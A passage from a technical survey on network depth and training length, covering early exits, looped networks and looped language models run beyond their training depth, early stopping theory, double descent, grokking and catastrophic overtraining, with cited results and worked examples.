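In the CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy at a given threshold was nearly identical for networks with 18, 36 and 54 blocks. Looser thresholds let images exit earlier but lowered accuracy in every network. The average exit depth was almost the same for training and test images. Images that the network ultimately misclassified had higher entropy on average, so they were less likely to exit early.

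That saves compute but limits what early exits can do about destructive overthinking. Suppose an exit predicts the right label with 60% confidence and a later layer changes it to a wrong one. If the threshold is 90%, the image continues to the later layer and the right answer is lost. A threshold of 60% keeps the right answer for this image, but it also accepts wrong answers on other images that later layers would have corrected.

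More exits give the network more chances to stop. When there was an exit after every block, images left the network earlier and accuracy was lower than when there was an exit after every sixth block.

Training the exits together with the network can also reduce accuracy, because the early layers must serve two purposes. On Tiny ImageNet, the 54-block network had a test accuracy of 58.3% with exits after every block and 55.9% with exits after every sixth, while an earlier study reported 62.4% for the same architecture without exits. γ controls this trade-off. In tests on CIFAR-10, values of 0.2 or more clearly worsened the final output, and values of 0.002 or less left the early exits too inaccurate to use.

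### Removing idle final blocks

If the last blocks do almost nothing, one can delete them. This saves compute on every input and needs no threshold. Püttschneider, Heilig and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Optimal Control Perspective of ResNet Training*, trained 54-block networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a loss at every block and a weight penalty. In networks with the same number of channels throughout, the corrections added by later blocks shrank towards zero, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 stopped improving after about 12 blocks. They then kept only the first 12 blocks and measured the test accuracy, without any further training:

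| Network | 54 blocks, loss only at the end | 54 blocks, loss at every block | The same network cut to 12 blocks | 12 blocks trained from scratch, loss only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width, CIFAR-10 | 93.05% | 91.64% | 91.26% | 91.43% |
| Constant width, CIFAR-100 | 71.94% | 69.18% | 66.66% | 68.77% |
| Standard ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.28% | 92.91% | 78.64% | 85.93% |

On CIFAR-10, training the constant-width network with a loss at every block lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Cutting it from 4.0 to 0.9 million parameters lowered accuracy by another 0.4 points, which is within the sampling error of 10,000 test images. A 12-block network trained from scratch was as accurate as the cut one, so the method's main benefit is finding a suitable depth in a single training run. On CIFAR-100, the cut lowered accuracy by a further 2.5 points, and the network trained from scratch was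 2 points more accurate than the cut one.

Cutting a standard ResNet was much more harmful. Its channels double twice, from 16 to 32 to 64, and the first 12 blocks are all in the narrow first stage. Deleting the blocks after them removes the wide layers that much of the network's performance depends on. A block that adds little within its stage can therefore be safe to remove even though the later stages are not.

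In all three rows, the most accurate network was the 54-block one trained with a loss only at the end. It beat the 12-block network trained the same way by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100 at constant width. Its later blocks helped on balance, even if they spoiled some answers. The final blocks became idle only when training rewarded the network for finishing early.

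## Repeating the same layers more often than in training

A weight-shared network, also called recurrent or looped, cannot switch off its last iterations because it applies one block repeatedly. The image-restoration network of Effland and colleagues is an example. But training does not fix the depth of such a network, so one trained with 10 iterations can run for 11 or 1,000 on a new input without new weights. Each iteration is a full-size step of the same update, so extra iterations lengthen the horizon without making the steps finer.

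Repeating the layers more often than in training makes it possible to test directly whether the extra repetitions help on problems harder than any in the training set. Such problems are shifted inputs, and solving them is extrapolation.

### Small mazes in training, larger ones in the test

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained convolutional ResNets with one shared block on easy examples of three tasks and tested them on harder ones.

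| Task | Training set | Harder test set |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 10,000 strings of 32 bits | strings of 40 and 44 bits |
| Mazes | 50,000 mazes of size 9×9 | 10,000 mazes of size 13×13 |
| Chess | 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 | 100,000 puzzles rated above 1,385 |

In the prefix-sum task, each output bit is 1 if the input contains an odd number of ones up to that point, so the input 1, 0, 0, 1 gives 1, 1, 1, 0. In a maze, the network must mark the shortest path, and one wrong pixel makes the whole answer wrong. In chess, it must pick the best next move.

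The shared block has four layers, so a network with 10 iterations is 44 layers deep, counting the layers before and after the loop. At that depth, networks with shared weights solved 31% of 40-bit strings, slightly more than the 25% solved by networks with separate weights. When the shared-weight networks ran for more iterations than in training, they solved over 90% of the harder strings. Ordinary networks, with separate weights in each layer, did worse even with up to 528 layers, never exceeding 53% on 40-bit strings or 27% on 44-bit strings.

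Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger test mazes, and more than 70% when run for five extra iterations at test time. The gain in chess was modest.

On new problems of the training size, extra iterations lowered accuracy by a few tenths of a percent. The networks already solved more than 99% of those strings and 97% of those mazes. The outputs after each iteration suggest why only harder problems benefit. On a 40-bit string, the network settled the early bits first and then the later ones, so a longer string took more iterations.

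In one maze, the network found the correct path, kept it for two iterations and then changed a few pixels. Schwarzschild and colleagues reduced the harm from such changes by using the output of the iteration with the highest confidence.

### Why accuracy collapses after many iterations

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) tested the original design on much larger jumps in difficulty, and it failed. They call this failure overthinking, a term Kaya and colleagues had used for ordinary networks whose later layers turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

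The networks were trained with at most 30 iterations on 32-bit strings and tested on 512-bit strings. The last output bit depends on the first input bit, and each layer moves information by one position, so a correct solution takes more than 500 layers, or about 100 iterations of a five-layer block. The original design solved no 512-bit strings. On 48-bit strings, its accuracy peaked at 95% after 42 iterations and then fell.

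Bansal and colleagues give two reasons why extra iterations can make the answer worse. The block receives the problem only at the start and then works from its own state, so it can't recover any detail of the problem that an imperfect update distorts. Training also measures the loss after a fixed number of iterations, so the network can learn behaviour that produces the right answer at iteration 30 and ruins it later.

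Their remedy for the lost detail, called recall, feeds an exact copy of the problem into the block at every iteration, alongside the state. To stop the network from adapting to one iteration count, they add a progressive loss, which rewards progress from any starting state. For each batch, they draw two random numbers that add up to at most 30, say 12 and 7. The network runs for 12 iterations, then for 7 more from the resulting state. They then adjust the weights to improve the answer, tracing gradients through the last 7 iterations only. The state after the first run may be early or late, clean or distorted, so the network has to learn an update that helps in all of these cases.

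| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, separate weights | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Shared weights | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Shared weights, progressive loss | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Shared weights, recall | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Shared weights, recall and progressive loss | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

These are the best accuracies over all the iteration counts tried. On strings, recall accounted for nearly all of the improvement, but with the progressive loss added, accuracy peaked at 237 iterations instead of 466. On mazes, the progressive loss mattered more and made results much more consistent across training runs. On chess, only networks with both changes kept their accuracy, while the others declined after about 70 iterations. The averages leave out runs that fitted less than 99% of their training data, including about half of the chess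 runs, so a typical attempt may do worse.

Networks with both changes also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel. These runs used 2,000 iterations, or about 10,000 layers, a hundred times the greatest depth in the experiments of Nichani and colleagues, where test loss rose with depth.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a loss at every iteration, with weights that increase over the run. Like the objectives in the previous section, this rewards an early answer. In preliminary tests, networks trained this way on small problems solved 72% of the 512-bit strings and 94% of the 33×33 mazes, but none of the 59×59 mazes.

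### When extra iterations are safe

In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues ran a network on one maze for 50 iterations, then replaced its state with the state from a different maze. Networks with recall still solved the original maze in at least 97% of cases, while networks without it never did. With recall, the result depends on the problem and hardly at all on the state the iterations start from.

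Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call this property path independence. A network has it for a given input if its iterations end in the same long-run behaviour from every starting state. The usual case is convergence to a single fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. Their examples are two updates of a single number:

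- x → (x + 1)/2 is stable. Starting from 0 it gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and starting from 10 it gives 5.5, 3.25, 2.125 and so on. Both sequences approach 1.
- x → x + 1 never settles. After 10 iterations it has reached 10 or 20, depending on the start, and after 20 iterations 20 or 30.

With the stable update, running too long does no harm. With the other, the result is right only at one particular iteration count.

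A fixed point at the right answer does not by itself make extra iterations safe. The update x → 2x − 1 also leaves 1 unchanged, but each iteration doubles any error, so a start at 1.01 reaches 11.24 after 10 iterations. Extra iterations are safe if the update is also a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two states by at least some fixed factor. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeating it converges to that point from any start. The stable example halves the error each time, so less than 0.1% of the initial error remains after 10 iterations.

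The same arithmetic shows why the network needs to receive its input at every iteration. Repeating the update x → (x + 1)/2 brings x to 1 whatever the problem is. If the input p is part of the rule, as in x → (x + p)/2, x approaches p instead. If a network receives the problem only as its starting state, its answer must depend on that state, or it would be the same for every problem.

Anil and colleagues measure path independence by running a network twice on the same input, once from its usual starting state and once from the end state of a different input, and comparing the directions of the two results. A score of 1 means the directions match. On 13×13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze, and one with a score of 0.32 solved 87%. When the researchers searched for the most harmful starting states, the first network still solved every maze and the second solved none.

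An experiment retrained 12 prefix-sum networks to test whether path independence causes better extrapolation. Starting some training examples from random states, or randomly varying the number of iterations, raised both the path-independence score and the accuracy on longer strings. Penalising agreement between different starting states lowered both.

Strict convergence was not necessary. One maze network cycled through a set of states and still solved 99.98% of its mazes. Some very shallow networks were far from converging during training and did poorly at their training depth, yet solved the task perfectly when run for many more iterations. Path independence does not guarantee a correct answer, since a network can reach the same wrong answer from every starting state.

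### Language models with loops

A looped language model passes its text through a few ordinary layers, then through a shared stack of layers several times, and then predicts the next token. Some models omit the ordinary layers. Adding loops increases the computation per token without enlarging the model or lengthening the text. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this design.

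Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that loops through a shared stack of four layers. Like Bansal and colleagues, they fed the input in again at every loop. They also started from a random state and drew the number of loops at random for each training batch, with a mean of 32. When they tested the model with 1 to 64 loops, accuracy rose and then levelled off. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from zero with one loop to 35% with 32.

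On harder tasks, accuracy levelled off after more loops. On the harder part of the ARC science questions, it stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the model received no worked examples, and after about 32 when it received 25 or more. The evidence is less consistent for HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation. Geiping and colleagues report that accuracy is close to its peak with 8 loops, but their results also show it rising from 45% with 8 loops to 65% with 32.

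The test did not go far outside the training range, since roughly one training batch in twenty ran for more than 64 loops under the reported training distribution. Models whose block received the current loop number could not extrapolate, which fits the argument of Bansal and colleagues against behaviour tied to the iteration number.

The Ouro models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used far fewer loops. Training began with 8, became unstable and continued with 4. The table shows accuracy in per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The Thinking models had extra training on written-out reasoning.

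| Model and test | 1 loop | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B base, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| 2.6B base, MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 59.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 39.3 |

The base models lost 2 to 3 points at twice their training depth, while the larger Thinking model lost almost half of its accuracy. One plausible reason is that its answers are long. Each token becomes input for all later ones, so a slightly higher error rate per token can compound over a long solution.

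### Stable states that give wrong answers

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, studied the collapse in small transformers that learned to add four-digit numbers with 4 loops of a single layer. With Pre-Layer Normalization, the design that Sun and colleagues blame for the curse of depth, the state kept growing from loop to loop, and accuracy held for a few extra loops before collapsing. When the layer instead normalised its state after adding the correction, the state stayed bounded but soon settled where the answers were wrong, because a stable fixed point is useful only if training has put it at the right answer.

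Randomly varying the number of loops during training kept accuracy up over many more loops in one of the designs that normalise before the correction. Yang and colleagues combined this with a penalty on the spectral radius, the factor by which a small disturbance eventually grows or shrinks per loop. This factor is 1/2 for the stable update above and 2 for x → 2x − 1. With both, accuracy on the addition task held up reliably as the loops increased. On GSM8K, the accuracy of Ouro-1.4B, a full-size language model, fell 20.47% from its peak after 8 loops, while that of the version trained with the new method fell 8.26% from a higher peak.

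Other recent models level off beyond their training depth. *dLoop* (2026) adds loops to a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage over several steps. After training with 0 to 3 extra loops, the model scored 78.1% on GSM8K with 4 and 78.4% with 5, close to its result with 3. A model trained only with 2 extra loops was less flexible, scoring 71.7% without them, against 75.0% for the model trained at several depths. *Parcae* (2026) prevents runaway growth by limiting how strongly the weights that re-feed the input can stretch it. It reports that the gain from each extra loop at test time shrinks exponentially as performance approaches a ceiling.

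The longest runs come from InfiLoop, a small puzzle-solving model with 7 million parameters, which Liu (2026) proposed in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. Liu observed that noisy updates in looped transformers overwrite correct intermediate results and even undo finished solutions. InfiLoop keeps a running summary of its earlier states and learns how much of each new update to apply. It solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, and its accuracy was still rising beyond 20,000 steps at test time.

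A Sudoku has one solution, so the network's state should reach a fixed point, where it stops changing, once the network finds that solution. Some tasks have no such fixed point. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) trains models to advance a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all change at each step according to a fixed rule. If the task is to give the grid after 60 steps, a 61st iteration gives the wrong grid even when every update is correct. The paper argues that a fixed point is the wrong target here, but that methods for stabilising one still help. One model with such a method stayed accurate to depth 60 in every training run and damped disturbances faster than any other model tested.

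## Training for longer and stopping early

Longer training changes a network's weights, unlike running a looped network for more iterations. Whether longer training helps depends largely on what the network has left to learn, because gradient descent fits the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker, noisier ones later.

### Strong directions first

Linear regression shows this exactly. The training inputs vary along several perpendicular directions, and s is their variance along one of them. The model starts with zero weights and trains on the squared error in very small steps. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give the exact solution. Let t be the training time, here the step size multiplied by the number of steps. By time t, the model has learned a share

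1 − exp(−ts)

of the coefficient that a complete fit would give that direction. The gradient along a direction is proportional to s, so the gap to the complete fit closes a hundred times faster when s is a hundred times larger. At t = 10, the share is almost 1 for s = 1 but only 0.095 for s = 0.01. At t = 1,000, the model has fitted both.

Learning a direction removes one error and adds another. If b is the true coefficient, σ² the variance of the label noise and n the number of examples, the direction adds

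s · b² · exp(−2ts) + (σ²/n) · (1 − exp(−ts))²

to the squared error on unseen inputs, provided that these vary as much as the training inputs. The first term is the part of the true relation not yet learned, and the second is fitted noise. The noise term grows towards σ²/n in every direction, but the true relation contributes less in weak directions because of the factor s.

Take b = 1 and σ²/n = 0.01. A direction with s = 1 should be learned almost completely, because that reduces its error from 1 to 0.01. With s = 0.01, learning nothing and learning everything both give an error of 0.01. Learning half, which happens at t = 69, gives the lowest error, 0.005. With noisier labels, the best time to stop would be earlier.

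### Stopping early as a penalty on the weights

Ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the average squared error, also learns weak directions less completely. Trained to the end, it learns a share s/(s + λ) of each. With λ = 1/t, the two methods behave alike:

| Training time t | s = 1, stopped at t | s = 1, ridge with λ = 1/t | s = 0.01, stopped at t | s = 0.01, ridge with λ = 1/t |
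|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.909 |

Ali and colleagues prove that, for every stopping time t, the error in the stopped model's coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. The part not yet learned is never larger than under ridge, and the share learned is at most 1.2985 times as large. The error due to noise is proportional to the square of the share learned, and 1.2985² ≈ 1.69. For predictions on new inputs, they prove the bound only on average over random true coefficients.

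When t and λ are both tuned for the lowest error, the stopped model's error on that same average is at most 1.22 times that of the model with penalty λ. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the two errors differed by 0.4%.

Training ten times longer acts much like cutting the weight penalty to a tenth. Lengthening the horizon tenfold has a similar effect in neural ODEs with one trained matrix per block. According to *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024), stopping early helps when the ridge penalty is weaker than its best value, and brings the error close to what the best penalty would achieve, but training to convergence is better when the penalty is at or above that value.

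### How to choose the stopping point

The best stopping time depends on the noise and the true coefficients, which are unknown, so practitioners estimate it with a validation set. They measure the loss on these held-out examples at regular intervals and save the weights whenever the loss reaches a new low. They stop when it has not improved for a set number of checks, called the patience, and then restore the last saved weights.

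Suppose the validation loss after each of eight passes is 0.90, 0.71, 0.62, 0.64, 0.60, 0.61, 0.63 and 0.62. With a patience of three checks, training stops after the eighth pass and keeps the weights from the fifth. With a patience of one, it stops after the fourth pass and keeps the weights from the third, missing the lower loss at the fifth.

Early stopping leaves fewer examples for training. Holding out 5,000 of 50,000 examples reduces n to 45,000, which raises σ²/n by 11%. One can then retrain on all 50,000 for the number of steps that worked best, but no held-out examples remain to check the second run. A fair estimate of the final error still needs a separate test set, which takes up more examples.

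### Overconfidence in models that fit every label

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that stopping early can make a large difference for classifiers with more parameters than examples. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs into the probability of one of two labels. In their setting, the labels are noisy, but the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, so some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. Scaling up those weights always reduces the training loss, so they grow indefinitely unless their size is penalised.

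Growing weights make the model too confident. If a label is correct with a true probability of 70%, predicting 70% gives an average loss of 0.61 nats, while predicting 99.99% gives about 2.8, although the predicted label is the same. Wu and colleagues prove that the loss on unseen inputs grows without limit as training continues. They also prove that, with a well-chosen stopping time, the loss approaches the lowest possible value as the number of examples grows, so the predicted probabilities approach the true ones.

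Stopping early can also reduce the number of inputs a model mislabels. For one class of problems, Wu and colleagues show that any model that fits every training label has an excess error of at least order 1/√(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. At that rate, halving the excess error of a model trained on 1,000 examples would take about 10¹² examples. For a stopped model, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the accuracy required. These problems have many irrelevant dimensions, and the result does not contradict proofs of benign overfitting for other kinds of data.

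The theorems' stopping rule cannot be used in practice. It stops training when the training loss falls to that of the true weights, or of a simplified version of them, which requires knowing the true weights. The theorems therefore describe what an ideal choice of stopping time can achieve.

Wu and colleagues also extend the comparison between early stopping and a weight penalty beyond squared error. For any smooth, convex loss, the weights from the two methods point in directions at most 45 degrees apart, and their sizes differ by a factor of at most 3.4. Deep networks do not have convex losses, so for them the comparison is only a guide.

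### When test error falls a second time

Nakkiran and colleagues found that held-out error can rise during training and then fall again, which they call epoch-wise double descent (an epoch is one pass over the training data). Most stopping rules are based on the assumption that the error will keep rising once it starts. The team trained ResNet18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs, with 20% of the labels replaced at random. Test error fell steadily in the small networks. In medium-sized ones, just large enough to fit the training set, it fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. In large networks it fell, rose as they came close to fitting every label, and fell again.

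"Deep Double Descent" explains why test error can fall, rise and fall again during training in terms of effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises this number, so a large network can pass through the interpolation threshold, where the number roughly equals the size of the training set, just as networks can when they are made wider. In some of the paper's runs with 10% label noise, test error was lower at the end of training than at its first minimum.

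When test error has two minima during training, either can be the lower one. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports experiments with networks trained on CIFAR-10, using up to 10% label noise and ten random seeds per setting. Without noise, test error fell throughout training at every width, so there was no reason to stop early. With 10% noise, wide networks showed a strong double descent, and the first minimum was lower than the second. The paper also identifies conditions in which stopping early does worse than training to the end.

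*Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing* (2021) reports that double descent needs noisy labels in the held-out set as well as the training set. But Nakkiran and colleagues saw the second descent when measuring error against correct labels, so noisy held-out labels can't be necessary in general. The 2021 paper also reports that double descent appears when the learning rate is too small, and that raising the rate can hide the pattern without removing it.

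In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) offer an explanation for two dips in test error during training that doesn't involve passing through a threshold. In linear regression, each direction in the data has its own U-shaped error curve over training time, and a strong direction reaches its minimum before a weak one. The total error is the sum of these curves, so it can dip twice.

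Their example has two features with variances 1 and 0.0225, true coefficients 1.5 and 10, and a step size of 0.05. Both contribute equally to the answer, but the model learns the first about 44 times faster. If σ²/n = 1.5, the formula gives these errors, leaving out the noise in fresh labels:

| Step | Error from feature 1 | Error from feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
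| 18 | 0.90 | 2.16 | 3.06 |
| 70 | 1.42 | 1.93 | 3.35 |
| 814 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| very many | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The total error rises after step 18 because the model is fitting noise in the first feature and has barely begun to learn the second. Stopping at step 18 would miss the lower error at step 814. It is better to increase the step size for the second feature until both features reach their best point at step 18, which gives a total error of 1.80.

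Heckel and Yilmaz found that the early layers of a 5-layer convolutional network learned faster than the last one, while in ResNet-18 the later layers learned faster than the early ones. Adjusting the step size for each layer removed the double descent over training time and lowered the error at the best stopping point. They also found that variance grew throughout training in the convolutional network, whereas in the usual explanation of double descent in model size, variance rises and then falls. Double descent over training time therefore seems to need its own explanation, at least in that network.

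### Grokking

Sometimes test accuracy stays poor long after a network has fitted its training data, then improves abruptly. Alethea Power and colleagues named this grokking in 2022, after observing it in small transformers trained on arithmetic tables. One network learned division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96, from half of all possible problems. It answered nearly all its training problems correctly within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million steps to do the same on the rest. A rule that stopped training after 10,000 steps without improvement on unseen problems would have ended that run before the network learned to solve them.

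*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay as the number of passes between 99% training accuracy and 98% validation accuracy, and attributes it to a competition between the time a network needs to memorise and the time it needs to generalise. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes related explanations, in which an explicit or implicit penalty gradually favours a generalising solution over a competing memorising one.

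Part of the delay before a model predicts well on new inputs can be calculated in a linear model with more dimensions than examples. The training data do not vary at all in some directions, so only weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small share at each step, changes the starting weights there. If s = 1 in the other directions and weight decay removes a share 0.001 per unit of time, the model has fitted 99% of the training data by t = 5, but the leftover starting weights take until t = 4,600 to shrink to 1% of their initial size. Until then they add random errors to predictions on new inputs, which do vary in those directions. Starting from smaller weights removes most of the delay. Predictions eventually become accurate only if the true answer barely depends on the directions missing from the training data.

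Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that a linear regression model trained with weight decay can fit its training data early, predict badly on unseen inputs for a long time and eventually reach an arbitrarily small error on them, a pattern called grokking. They show how the training settings can lengthen or remove the delay, and their formulas also described its behaviour in nonlinear networks. They conclude that grokking results from particular training conditions and can be avoided without a new architecture.

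*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives grokking without weight decay, so weight decay can't fully explain it. In that paper's model, the delay also depends on the starting weights, the strength of the true pattern and the number of examples per dimension. Near the interpolation threshold, leftover errors in irrelevant coefficients can keep accuracy below a target even when the important coefficient is almost right.

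It is unclear how often this delayed improvement matters outside small arithmetic tasks. A validation curve that has been flat for a long time does not show whether an improvement is coming, and *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still describes the length of the delay as the central open question.

### Robust overfitting and repeated text

Other networks get worse with long training and do not recover. Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to resist tiny pixel changes chosen to fool it. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found on four image datasets that the error on altered test images was lowest soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose while the error on altered training images kept falling. Stopping early matched the gains of almost all the more elaborate methods proposed since the original form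 of adversarial training, and no other single remedy clearly beat it. Double descent also occurred as they widened the networks, but it did not explain this rise during training.

Training on each text only once protects language models from overfitting, but developers who run short of text repeat it. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues reported in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to about four passes over the same text worked nearly as well as training on an equal amount of new text. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all.

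Uneven repetition can do more damage. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Danny Hernandez and colleagues (2022) repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times while keeping 90% of the training text unique. A model with 800 million parameters did about as well as a model half its size. The average number of passes can therefore look safe even when a small part of the data is repeated too often.

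### Overtrained language models

Long training on fresh text can also cause harm that appears only later. Developers first train a language model on general text (pretraining), then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, for instance to follow instructions. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the billion-parameter model OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining.

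Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more text. After fine-tuning on a set of conversations, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions, than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It performed only as well as copies pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. It differs from overfitting as defined earlier because the pretrained model's error on unseen text was still falling.

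The effect varied with the task and the model. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, its score on that task kept rising with longer pretraining, although some of its other abilities declined. The effect was not found in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to change. They trained small models, of 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights. The noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. With noise added, error fell and then rose as pretraining time increased, and with larger noise it began to rise sooner.

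A linear network with two weight matrices shows why. During pretraining it learns directions in order of strength, and learning one of strength a lowers the loss by a². That direction also gives later noise a new way to do harm. If each matrix has d rows and columns and the noise in each weight has variance γ², the extra harm is 2dγ²a. Learning the direction therefore makes the disturbed network worse when

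a < 2dγ²

When d = 100 and γ = 0.02, this applies to directions weaker than 0.08, all of which would have improved the network without the disturbance.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the problem to the learning rate. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of pretraining, which lets the weights settle in sharper regions of the loss surface, where a small change to them raises the loss more. In two models whose learning rate stayed constant before a final cut, sharpness stayed level until the cut and then rose steeply. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, the damage from fine-tuning rose at the same point. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and most of their fine-tuning experiments used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

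This criticism applies to the OLMo-1B comparison, because the saved copies came from one run in which the learning rate was falling. It does not explain the results of the controlled experiments, in which Springer and colleagues reduced the learning rate to zero for every model and still found that models pretrained for longer were more sensitive. The learning rate and the amount of text probably both affect sensitivity.

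If sharpness causes the harm, reducing it should help. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, using a method that adjusts the weights to lower the loss at a nearby setting of the weights, chosen because the loss there is higher. Fine-tuning a 60-million-parameter model on computer code raised its loss on general text by 0.1 when it had been pretrained with this method and by 0.5 when it had been pretrained in the ordinary way. The advantage grew with the amount of pretraining. It remained when they compared models with equal pretraining loss, so it was not simply a result of slower training. Using the method for only the last 50 billion tokens of a 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining reduced the ability lost after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%.

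### Why validation can choose the wrong moment

A validation set drawn from the training distribution measures error on unseen inputs from that distribution. For inputs from a different distribution, the best stopping time can be earlier or later than the one that minimises validation error. In linear regression, an error in a coefficient adds to prediction error in proportion to how much new inputs vary along its direction, so Ali and colleagues' formula for error on new inputs contains the covariance of those inputs.

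Suppose one feature has variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1, and another has variance 0.1 and a true coefficient of 0. With σ²/n = 0.01, the error on unseen inputs is lowest at training time t = 3.9. If the irrelevant feature has variance 10 in the shifted inputs, the noise fitted to it adds far more error, and the best training time falls to about 2.1.

| Stopping time | Error on unseen inputs | Error on shifted inputs |
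|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.023 | 0.059 |
| 3.9 | 0.011 | 0.114 |

Validation would choose the later time, which halves the error on unseen inputs and almost doubles it on shifted ones.

Relying on a validation set can also lead to stopping too early. In the earlier example, the two directions have s = 1 and s = 0.01, and both have a true coefficient of 1. Training from t = 4.6 to t = 69 lowers the error on unseen inputs only from 0.019 to 0.015, an improvement that a small validation set could easily miss. If shifted inputs have a variance of 1 along the weak direction, the same extra training lowers their error from 0.92 to 0.51.

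Language-model developers face a similar problem when they judge a pretrained model by its loss on held-out text and then fine-tune it for another task. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) compared the usual falling learning rates with one that stayed constant after a short warm-up. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the constant rate gave a validation loss 0.127 nats higher than the best alternative, but after fine-tuning that model scored 1.1 points higher than the best alternative on an average of three tests. With 1 billion parameters, its loss was 0.071 higher and its later score 0.3 points better. The gains were small, but at both sizes the constant rate had the higher validation loss and the better score after fine-tuning. Yano and colleagues changed the learning rate directly and found that the constant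 rate led to less sharp weights, which also supports the argument of Rofin and colleagues.

Springer and colleagues found the same conflict during fine-tuning. When they used the learning rate that worked best on the new task, longer pretraining in several cases worsened the model's loss on general text but not its loss on the task. A smaller learning rate sometimes preserved the general abilities but gave a worse result on the task. Choosing where to stop therefore requires measuring performance on general text as well as on the task, if both matter.

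## Weight decay, random layer dropping and other regularisers

Early stopping limits the number of training steps without changing the steps themselves. The other standard remedies change the steps, the network or the data. Most are called regularisers, although several help mainly by making training more effective.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small share at each training step. With learning rate η, decay coefficient d and gradient g, the update for a weight w is

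w ← (1 − ηd) · w − η · g

In plain gradient descent, weight decay with coefficient d gives exactly the same steps as adding a penalty of (d/2) · w² to the loss, because the gradient of that penalty is d · w. This is the weight penalty from the earlier sections, with λ = d/2.

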